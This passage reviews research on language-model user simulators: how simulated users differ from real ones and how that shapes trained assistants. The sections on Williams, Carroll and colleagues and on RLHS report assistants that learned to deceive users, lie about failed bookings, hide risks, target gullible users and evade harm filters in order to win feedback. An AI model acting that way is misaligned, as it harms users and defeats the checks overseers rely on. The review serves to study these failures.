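A simulated person can differ from a real one in many more ways in a conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to act as customers in τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. The test has 165 tasks set in an airline and a shop, such as returning an air purifier. Three people did each task, and 31 language models then played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the customer-service agent in the main comparison.

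The User-Sim Index summarises the similarity between simulated and real customers on a scale from 0 to 100. For most habits, Zhou and colleagues compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The result is 100 if the rates are equal and falls towards zero as the difference between them grows. The table applies the formula to some of GPT-4o's habits.

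| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Switch to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The index averages six scores:

index = (style + information + clarification + reactions + ratings + outcomes) / 6

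The first four scores compare how simulated and real customers write, how much detail they give and when, how they express doubt or ask questions, and how they react when things go wrong. The ratings score compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's ratings. The outcomes score compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Ratings | Outcomes | Index |
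|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 88.9 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 43.6 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 89.9 | 61.7 |

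DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, but the separate scores are more informative than the index. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, did nearly as well as people on outcomes but wrote and reacted very differently from them. It might be useful for estimating how often an agent succeeds, but it would give the agent little practice with the way real customers talk.

The index also captures little of the variation between people, because most of its measures are average rates for the whole group. Suppose half of real customers were polite in 30 per cent of their messages and the other half never were. A simulator in which every customer was polite in 15 per cent of messages would get a perfect match on politeness.

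#### When the agent makes a mistake

Two conversations about the same airline task show how real and simulated customers can react differently. A person who wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago bluntly told the agent more than once that it had the wrong reservation. In the other conversation, GPT-4o played the customer. When the agent pointed out that one reservation was for a trip between Seattle and Dallas, the simulated customer apologised and asked it to add three bags to that reservation anyway.

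Simulated customers gave more information at the start than real ones did. A person returning an air purifier answered a request for details with only a name and postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three turns.

Zhou and colleagues describe the result as an "easy mode" for agents. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with a simulated customer, and it succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people. Simulated customers also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the scale's length, although it slightly underestimated how often the agent had completed the task.

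The faults are hard to correct one at a time. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and get frustrated after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people on those tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the 6 per cent for people, and frustration did not increase. The model's score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

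#### People who were also playing a part

The 451 people played customers by following assigned instructions, and they had no personal stake in the outcome. A real customer about to lose the price of a flight might be less patient, or explain the problem more carefully. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of role-play, which keeps the tasks equal but does not show how either differs from real customer service.

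The quality checks may also have removed some human variety. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether participants had played their part properly, and kept only the conversations that passed. In a trial, the GPT-5 judge rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that a researcher had accepted. All participants lived in the United States, and 89 per cent gave English as their main language.

A program computes the reactions score by counting words that express emotion or accusation, and phrases that signal a change of approach, in all of the customer's messages. It does not check whether the agent had just made a mistake, so a simulator could get a high score by being annoyed at the wrong moments.

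### Simulated users in coding and writing

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) directly compared the spread of behaviour among real and simulated users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations in which people pursued their own goals. A language model summarised what each person wanted, and 24 simulators then pursued the same goals with Qwen3.5-122B as the assistant.

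Another language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation under six headings. These covered the user's requests, their responses to the assistant, the background they gave, their style, and two standard ways of labelling what each message does, such as informing or agreeing. A program turned each description into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into 500 groups of similar behaviour. Let P(c) be the share of real conversations in group c, and Q(c) the share of simulated ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q is

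KL(P, Q) = Σ_c P(c) log(P(c) / Q(c))

This figure is high if people often do things that the simulator rarely does. Swapping P and Q gives a figure that is high if the simulator often does things that people rarely do. For example, suppose users are either terse or talkative, and 20 per cent of people are terse but only 1 per cent of simulated users are. The first figure is then 0.43 and the second is 0.18. If 1 per cent of people and 20 per cent of simulated users were terse, the figures would swap.

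The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both kinds of failure. It compares each of P and Q with the midpoint between them and averages the two results. Zero means the distributions are identical.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
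| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.387 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Every simulator differed from real users much more than real users differed from each other, and the gap was larger for writing. For every simulator, a simple classifier could use the descriptions to tell real users from simulated ones with at least 91 per cent accuracy.

Part of the gap between simulated and real users may come from the assistant. The real users in WildChat talked to older chatbots, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5. A better assistant makes fewer errors for its user to correct, so even a perfect simulator might have behaved differently from the WildChat users. The comparison between real users does not correct for this, because both sets of users came from WildChat. The ranking of the simulators is more reliable than the size of the gap, since they all talked to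 the same assistant. The ranking also changed little when Mehri and colleagues varied the number of groups or the method of sorting.

#### Behaviours captured, missed and invented

Mehri and colleagues then looked for words typical of groups with mostly real users, groups with mostly simulated users, and groups with a balance of the two. They report the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding.

| Result | Typical behaviour |
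|---|---|
| Captured | Asks for alternatives, rejects proposed solutions, points out errors |
| Missed | Writes tersely, gives orders, treats the exchange as a transaction |
| Invented | Shows great enthusiasm, thanks the assistant warmly, says hello and goodbye |

The behaviours that simulators missed or invented fit what Zhou and colleagues found among simulated customers. The ones they captured are more surprising, since simulated customers often went along with an agent's mistakes. The task may explain the difference, because a simulated coder can compare a program with a stated goal, whereas the airline customer had to notice that the agent was talking about the wrong trip. Simulators also came fairly close to people in their requests and the background they gave, and did worst on style and on the labels for individual messages.

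The simulators resembled each other more than they resembled people. Divergence was below 0.10 in 30 per cent of comparisons between two simulators, but every simulator diverged from real users by at least 0.246. Testing an assistant with a second simulator may therefore repeat the first one's mistakes, especially if both models come from the same family.

### Whether stronger models make better simulated humans

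Zhou and colleagues compared each simulator's index with its score on Chatbot Arena, a ranking of models by users' preferences. They found no reliable link outside the GPT series, where the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 71.2 for GPT-4o and 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Among Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an index of 74.7, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an index of 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 had 59.2.

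In the coding and writing study, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two best general-purpose simulators. The two studies measured different things, so a model's rank on one task is a poor guide to its rank on another. Larger Gemma and gpt-oss models were consistently closer to real users than smaller ones, but Llama 3.1 8B was closer than Llama 3.3 70B.

Greater ability probably helps when a weaker model fails to understand the situation. In the trust games, Vicuna 13B often ignored the risk of trusting the other player, while GPT-4 responded to it much as people did. But once a model understands a task, further ability can take it past the human level. In the gambling study, the correlation with expected value rose from 0.80 for Llama 3 70B to 0.94 for GPT-4o, while the correlation with people's choices stayed at about 0.6. A literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players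 in Behavioural Games* (2026) also reports that more capable models tend to become more deterministic.

Training a model to be a good assistant may make it a worse simulated human. In a preliminary test on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B was closer to real users before it was trained as an assistant than after. That training rewards clear, polite and complete messages, and people asking for help often do not write that way.

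## What the trained agent inherits from its simulated partner

A simulated user can be much more polite and helpful than real people and still be good enough to train with. The most direct test is the experiment by Suh and colleagues, whose training loop the second section described.

### Changing only the simulated user

Their main experiment used four simulated users, all built on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B.

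- The basic simulator follows a prompt that tells it to play a user, stay vague at first and make occasional mistakes. It writes every message itself.
- The real-opening simulator has the same prompt, but its first message comes from a real person.
- The persona simulator also starts with a real message. In each conversation it plays a randomly chosen character, such as an impatient user, a careless typist or someone who wanders off topic.
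- The fine-tuned simulator learned from what users wrote in about 269,000 real WildChat conversations. It too starts with a real message.

Suh and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small assistant model, with each simulator. They used the same learning algorithm (GRPO), two judge models and scoring rules for every copy.

They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. A tie counts as half a win.

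| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the basic one | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |

About 100,000 conversations with the basic simulator produced no improvement that people could detect, but training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a moderate improvement. Participants often described the replies of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and natural, though some found them too long. They liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with the basic simulator, but often found them stiff and full of bullet points.

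### Personas and size

Suh and colleagues tested the other assistants only with automatic measures, mainly WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 conversations from real users. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and a separate set of judge models checks the reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

| Practice partner | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
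|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic simulator | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Real-opening simulator | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Persona simulator | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Unlike the basic simulator, the fine-tuned one starts with a real message, and its later messages are also more realistic. On WildBench, the real opening accounts for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap, and the later messages account for the other 4.9. The human study compared only the basic and fine-tuned versions, so it cannot separate the two effects.

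Suh and colleagues count personas among the methods that improve the assistant, but the evidence is mixed. In a direct comparison on WildBench, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with the real-opening simulator 51.0 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, however, the judges scored the assistant trained with personas about 2 points higher out of 100, well beyond the margin of error. A few personas seem to help a little, but much less than real users' messages do.

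Larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants. The share of requirements met rose from 60.7 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter simulator to 61.5 with 14 billion and 64.8 with 32 billion. With the prompted persona simulator, replacing Qwen2.5-14B with the newer Qwen3-14B left the share at about 57.5 per cent, and Qwen3-32B raised it to 59.2. Suh and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that size does not help prompted simulators, since the assistant trained with Qwen3-32B beat the one trained with Qwen3-14B 53.3 per cent of the time, just outside the 2.7-point margin of error. Still, the assistant trained with the largest prompted simulator did no better than the one trained with the smallest fine-tuned simulator.

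### Testing each assistant with the other simulators

In a cross-simulator test, an assistant works with a simulated human it did not train with. The scores below, out of 100, come from the judges that supplied the reward in training. The last row uses another fine-tuned simulator, which was trained on later WildChat conversations and was not used to train the assistants.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
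|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic simulator scored 88.5 with that simulator but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. About half of this 15.6-point drop occurred because the fine-tuned simulator is harder to satisfy, since the untrained assistant also scored 7.6 points lower with it. The gain over the untrained assistant is a fairer measure, and it shrank from 20 points to 12. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained at least 20 points with every partner in the table.

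In the first row, the assistant trained with the basic simulator scored 88.5 when tested with that simulator, while the assistant trained without it scored 88.7. Suh and colleagues suggest that training with a prompted simulator teaches an assistant to suit that simulator's particular habits, but that should have given the first assistant an advantage here. The scores fit better with the idea that training with the basic simulator provided too little practice with difficult users.

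The test ranked the two assistants in the same order as the human study, but it also showed a 12-point gain for the assistant trained with the basic simulator that people did not notice. The judges may have rewarded qualities that people care little about, or the fine-tuned simulator may still be easier to assist than a person.

Suh and colleagues also compared the assistants trained with the real-opening and fine-tuned simulators in short and long conversations. When the real-opening simulator played the user, the gap between the two assistants was about the same at both lengths. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, and the score of the one trained with the real-opening simulator fell faster. One would expect this if errors build up from turn to turn, as in the error bound of the second section, but some of it may be due to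 selection. The fine-tuned simulator ends the conversation once the simulated user's goal is met, so its long conversations are more likely to have gone badly. In the human study, the advantage of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow over the conversation, but the estimates for single turns are imprecise.

The prompted simulators in this experiment were fairly weak models. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.5, prompted to simulate a user, with a much smaller model that they had trained to behave like a user, partly on human conversations. They trained one agent with each simulator in the small environments of UserRL, then tested both agents with nine other simulated users, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The agent trained with the smaller simulator scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 points against 26.1. A more capable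 general model is therefore not necessarily a better practice partner, although this comparison also relies on simulated users.

### What the human study settles

WildBench and the fine-tuned simulator both draw on WildChat's users, so an assistant could have adapted to those users without improving with anyone else. The human study largely addresses this concern, because its participants came from a recruitment website and worked on topics that the researchers had listed.

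The benchmark results are more open to doubt. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment after removing WildBench's conversations from their simulators' training data. Their assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, met 28.8 per cent of WildBench's requirements before training, 39.8 per cent after practice with a prompted simulator and 40.6 per cent after practice with a fine-tuned one. When Suh and colleagues trained the same model, it met 37.8 per cent after practice with their real-opening simulator and 42.9 per cent after practice with their fine-tuned one, a gap of 5.1 points compared with 0.8 in the experiment by Naous, Boutilier and colleagues.

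The removed conversations may not explain the difference, since Suh and colleagues describe WildBench as already separate from the public WildChat data. Naous and colleagues also used much smaller simulators and a different judge, and they scored every turn. Their result still shows that fine-tuning a simulator on real messages does not always make it a much better partner. They did not test the trained assistants with people.

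The human study also addresses much of the worry about using language models as judges, since every assistant was trained with the same judges and the participants' choices did not depend on those judges. But participants chose between replies as soon as they appeared, and nobody had to submit the personal statement or publish the blog post, so they may have favored replies that looked good over ones that would have turned out to be more useful. Switching between two assistants in one conversation also makes it hard for either to benefit from asking a question that only helps several turns later.

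Suh and colleagues trained assistants with only 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A stronger assistant might already handle the situations that the basic simulator left out. The human tasks were also all writing, which showed some of the largest differences on WildBench. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the basic simulator, but there was no significant difference in maths or coding. People with coding problems might therefore have preferred neither assistant.

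Suh and colleagues also trained only one assistant for each combination of simulator and model size. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Every User Says It All* that three training runs with identical settings could differ by 6.1 points on a booking task. Chance could therefore explain some of the differences between the assistants, but probably not the overall ranking, which was the same for both model sizes.

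### Situations that never come up in training

The comparisons so far suggest that an assistant does worse with people when its simulated partner leaves out situations that people create. Suh and colleagues measured the difference in results. The missing situations are an inferred but well-supported explanation for it.

The best support comes from an assistant trained without a simulated user. Suh and colleagues took real WildChat conversations, stopped each one after a user's message, and trained the assistant to write the next reply. It met 61.0 per cent of WildBench's requirements, which tied with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and clearly beat every assistant trained with a prompted simulator. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests a single reply to an existing conversation. In full conversations with simulated users, training with the fine-tuned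 simulator was better by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

The fine-tuned simulator's value may therefore come more from the situations in its data than from its ability to respond. The Overcooked experiments with extra starting positions gave similar evidence. So a designer who has real conversations but only a prompted simulator may do better to train on the conversations directly.

The prompted simulators almost never ended the conversation, while the fine-tuned simulator usually stopped when the real user had. An assistant trained with a partner that never leaves always has another turn to fix a poor answer, so it may learn too little about getting the first answer right. Nobody has yet tested this by varying only the point at which the simulator leaves.

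Too little variation in the simulated user can cause a similar problem. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, at a temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0. At 0.1, which makes the user more predictable, the training reward kept rising while the agent did worse when a different model played the user. The agent trained at 1.0 did better with that other model. The agent trained at 0.1 does seem to have learned its partner's habits, such as which phrases would draw out extra hints. This effect was measured only with simulated users, not with people.

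### A partner who always cooperates

Simulated customers tend to be more cooperative than real ones, which makes an agent's task easier, as the previous section described. This suggests that an agent trained with them will rely on their help and fail without it.

Bao and colleagues tested this by masking parts of the simulated customer's replies. The customer model wrote a complete reply, but before the agent read it, a program replaced each sentence with "[inaudible]" at a set probability. The customer model was not shown which sentences were masked. The table gives success rates for Qwen3.5-4B agents in a shop and in a booking service, with complete replies and with a masking probability of 40 per cent.

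| Training | Shop, complete | Shop, masked | Bookings, complete | Bookings, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| With complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| With masked replies | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

When sentences went missing from the customer's replies, the agent trained with complete replies lost 12.7 points in the shop. The untrained agent lost 14.7, so the trained agent's drop doesn't show that training made it over-reliant on a helpful partner. In the booking service, the trained agent lost slightly more than the untrained one, 10.9 points against 8.3. In both places, the agent still handled missing sentences better after practice with a fully cooperative customer than it had before training.

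Practice with masked replies did not reliably help. Mixing masked and complete replies, or increasing the masking gradually, made no difference beyond the variation between training runs. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask about five times as often after a masked turn, but its success rate barely changed. Bao and colleagues found that the agents were poor at recognising which details they lacked, and flagged as missing about half of those they had already received.

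Part of the problem may be the learning algorithm. GRPO gives equal credit to a useful question and a pointless repeated search if they occur in the same conversation. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down what it needed, what was missing and what it had tried. Their algorithm then compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same point. With masked customers in the booking service, this raised the 4B agent's success rate from 74.8 to 81.5 per cent and a 2B agent's from 72.0 to 76.8 per cent. The 2B agent's gain is no larger than the differences they saw elsewhere between identical runs.

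These results weaken the simple argument that training with a cooperative partner makes an agent rely too much on cooperation. They do not rule out this problem with people, because a customer on a bad line is different from one who is bored, suspicious or unsure what they want. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), strategies that an assistant learned with imperfect simulated users carried over to human participants. However, people answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, an effect that the simulator's impatience rule was not designed to capture. The researchers suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. Over-reliance on cooperation is therefore still mostly an inference, and the one direct test gives it little support.

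### A partner who is easily pleased

When the simulated person also supplies the reward, an assistant can earn it by pleasing that person instead of helping. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this can go. They had a language model play users who rated replies with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Over repeated rounds, they trained the assistant, Llama 3 8B, to make replies with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely.

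| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | News that the booking worked | To lie about it, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with extreme views |

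The assistant had safety training and rarely did these things at the start, though it gave some poor advice and tended to agree about politics. The behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

In the first setting, Williams and colleagues then made most users give sensible feedback and only 2 per cent give gullible feedback. The assistant learned to encourage harmful wishes in the gullible users and behaved well with everyone else. The average reward shows why such a small share is enough:

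average reward = 0.98 × (reward from sensible users) + 0.02 × (reward from gullible users)

An assistant that treated everyone alike would get the most reward by pleasing the 98 per cent of users who are not gullible. But if anything in the conversation distinguishes the two groups, the assistant can maximise its reward from each separately. The share of gullible users then affects how quickly it learns to exploit them, but not whether exploiting them increases its reward. In these experiments, the assistant could tell the groups apart by a short description of the user's character, and the result did not depend on that description calling the user gullible.

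Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data reduced the harmful behaviour in the first setting only a little, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and showed none at all when only 2 per cent of users were gullible.

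All of this behaviour was measured only with simulated users, partly for ethical reasons. Williams and colleagues argue plausibly that some people probably give feedback like this, but the experiment does not show how many do or how strongly a real assistant would respond to them.

### Judging advice after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, examined how the harm affects people. In their main task, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks an assistant about three options. Only the assistant can see every product's features. During training, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistant, chose one product or none, and gave a preference between two such conversations.

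The researchers scored each decision by its real value to the customer:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the required feature
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, for buying a suitable one

Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and none of the three in the shop has 8K resolution. If the assistant says so, the customer buys nothing, and the value to the customer is 0. If the assistant claims that one of them is 8K, the customer buys it and leaves happy, but the value is −1. A customer who gives feedback before the television arrives will rate the lie higher than the honest answer. During training with this kind of feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value fell below zero.

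The remedy was to let the simulated customer learn how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback. In both cases, the customer's judgement depends on an expected value:

immediate judgement = expected value of the choice, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight judgement = expected value of the choice, given an outcome simulated without reference to the conversation

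The assistant can raise only the first figure by changing what the customer believes, because the simulated outcome behind the second does not depend on what the assistant said. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong. This removes the incentive to lie, but not every source of error. For example, the assistant can still learn to recommend a television that the simulation wrongly treats as 8K.

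They then compared two versions of Llama 3 8B in a study with 200 people. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the assistant about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant before and after learning whether the product met the requirement.

| Result with people | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
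| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is the clearest evidence that an assistant can pass a fault from its simulated partner on to real people. People who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. The setting was artificial, since participants chose from fixed questions, received prewritten replies and spent no money of their own. But the difference between the two assistants is large, and both trained with the same simulated customer.

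Like the simulated customer, real people gave the misleading assistant a good rating until they learned the outcome. Making the simulated customer more like a person would therefore not have solved this problem, but asking for its opinion later did. Participants in the study by Suh and colleagues likewise chose between replies before using them.

Having the simulated user supply the reward can still be useful because it saves computation. In later work by Naous and colleagues, a fine-tuned simulator privately rates each reply from 1 to 5 before it answers. Using these ratings as the reward cut training computation by more than half, because no separate judge was needed. The resulting assistant met 41.4 per cent of WildBench's requirements, compared with 41.1 per cent when a separate model judged the replies.

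The saving carries a risk that WildBench would probably not reveal. Naous and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between the simulator's ratings and those of real people in tutoring and writing conversations, which leaves considerable room for replies that the simulator rates higher than a person would. WildBench checks whether a reply meets a list of requirements, so an assistant that learned to flatter or mislead a small group of users could still score well on it.

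## Making simulated partners more like people

The most useful simulated user in the experiment by Suh and colleagues was trained on messages that real people typed to chatbots. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this method and described a simulated user called UserLM.

### Learning the human side of a conversation

UserLM learns in three steps from the same kind of recorded conversations as a chat assistant, but it learns to write the user's half instead of the assistant's.

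1. GPT-4o reads a recorded conversation and summarises in general terms what the person wanted. If the summary were too detailed, the simulator would just repeat it. Without a summary, a designer could not direct the simulator to a chosen task.
2. A program turns a conversation with K user messages into K + 1 training examples. In each of the first K, the model receives the goal and everything written so far, and has to produce the person's next message. In the last, it has to produce a marker that ends the conversation.
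3. Training raises the probability of what the person wrote. The model reads the assistant's words but gets no credit for predicting them.

The third step minimises

loss = −Σ_t m_t log p(x_t | goal, all earlier tokens)

where m_t is 1 for the person's tokens and the end markers, and 0 for everything else. Suh and colleagues give an example from their own training data. Someone asks, with a slip in the grammar, for a website as a PDF, and the assistant replies with instructions. The person asks whether it could do the job itself, the assistant apologises that it can't, and the person leaves. The simulator learns to write the clumsy request and the follow-up, and to leave without a word after the apology. It does not learn to write the apology.

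UserLM's recorded conversations came from WildChat. After removing near-duplicates, Naous, Laban and colleagues had 384,336 conversations, which they split by user so that no one's conversations appeared in both the training and test data. They started from base models, which have learned from general text but have not been trained as assistants. Starting from models already trained as assistants gave worse results on most measures.

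The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with GPT-4o prompted to play a user.

| Measure | People | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94% | 74% | 95% |
| Words shared with the summary of the goal | 1.7% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| Ends the conversation when the person did (F1 score, out of 100) | – | 1 | 64 |
| AI-text detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 90% | 3% | 80% |
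| Doesn't answer its own question when the assistant asks it to | – | 39% | 94% |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests another topic | – | 71% | 95% |

GPT-4o tended to revert to acting like an assistant. When the other side said it didn't know the answer to a quiz question, GPT-4o usually supplied it. The last two rows include no human data, though, and real people might give up on a question more than 5 per cent of the time.

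Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. UserLM-8B had a perplexity of 7.4 on people's messages in a separate collection of conversations, compared with 20.8 for the best prompted model. How much fine-tuning helps is less certain. On WildChat, Naous, Laban and colleagues measured a perplexity of 48.1 for the Llama 3 8B base model and 4.3 after fine-tuning. Suh and colleagues used the same base model and almost the same fine-tuning method, and measured 7.7 and 4.1. The results after fine-tuning are close, but those for the base model differ widely, probably because the two teams set up the test differently.

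#### A harder user or a more realistic one

Naous, Laban and colleagues then had UserLM-8B play a user bringing 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o, ten times each. GPT-4o scored 57.4 on average, compared with 74.6 when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. UserLM-8B repeated itself more than the GPT-4o user did and often added requirements of its own, such as a particular name for a function. The researchers conclude that the more realistic user exposes weaknesses in the assistant.

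The experiment shows that UserLM is harder to help, but no people attempted these tasks, so it doesn't show that people are equally hard to help. UserLM revealed only about 76 per cent of each task's details, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-4o, so the assistant sometimes had less to work with. The researchers also had to stop UserLM from ending conversations and discard messages that repeated earlier ones word for word. They discarded any message longer than 25 words as well, because long messages tended to give away the whole problem. That limit probably accounts for some of the drop.

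Fine-tuned simulators can get stuck repeating themselves, as the behavior-cloned cooks from 2019 did. When a simulator repeats a message, Suh and colleagues resample it at a slightly higher temperature.

### A poor customer but a good training partner

UserLM did badly in the customer-service comparison by Zhou and colleagues. It scored 62.0 out of 100 on the User-Sim Index, which measures how closely a simulator resembles real customers, while the best prompted model scored 76.0. The other three fine-tuned simulators did not do well either.

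| Simulated customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Ratings | Outcomes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER-8B | 37.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 89.1 | 67.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
| HumanLike-7B | 35.7 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 78.0 | 59.8 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 80.8 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 87.5 | 69.5 |

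UserLM gave 4.8 details, such as order numbers and email addresses, in each message, while people gave 2.6. It sounded certain in 10.6 per cent of messages, compared with 1.0 per cent for people. In some conversations it introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Yet a simulator built in nearly the same way was the best simulated partner in Suh and colleagues' experiment.

Model size explains little of this conflict. UserLM has 8 billion parameters and the main simulator in the training experiment had 14 billion, but an assistant trained with a 7-billion-parameter version of that simulator was almost as good. Prompted Qwen2.5-7B scored well above UserLM on the index, so a small model can play a customer passably.

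The difference in tasks is a better explanation. UserLM learned to pursue a goal summarised in general terms, in conversations cut off at 2,048 tokens, whereas a simulated customer has to follow detailed instructions about names, orders and conditions. Suh and colleagues expect their simulator to struggle with long instructions for the same reason. In their training experiment, the simulator had only a short goal to follow, and a real person had written the first message.

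Results from coding and writing support this explanation. When Mehri and colleagues compared the spread of behaviour among real and simulated users, UserLM-8B was the closest of 24 simulators to real users in writing, with a divergence of 0.411 against 0.466 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, its training data overlapped with the test conversations, which gave it an unfair advantage. HumanLM-opinion provides better evidence, since it had the lowest index of the four fine-tuned customers but practically tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for first place in coding (0.247 to 0.246). The two studies also measured resemblance differently, so the task may not account for the whole reversal.

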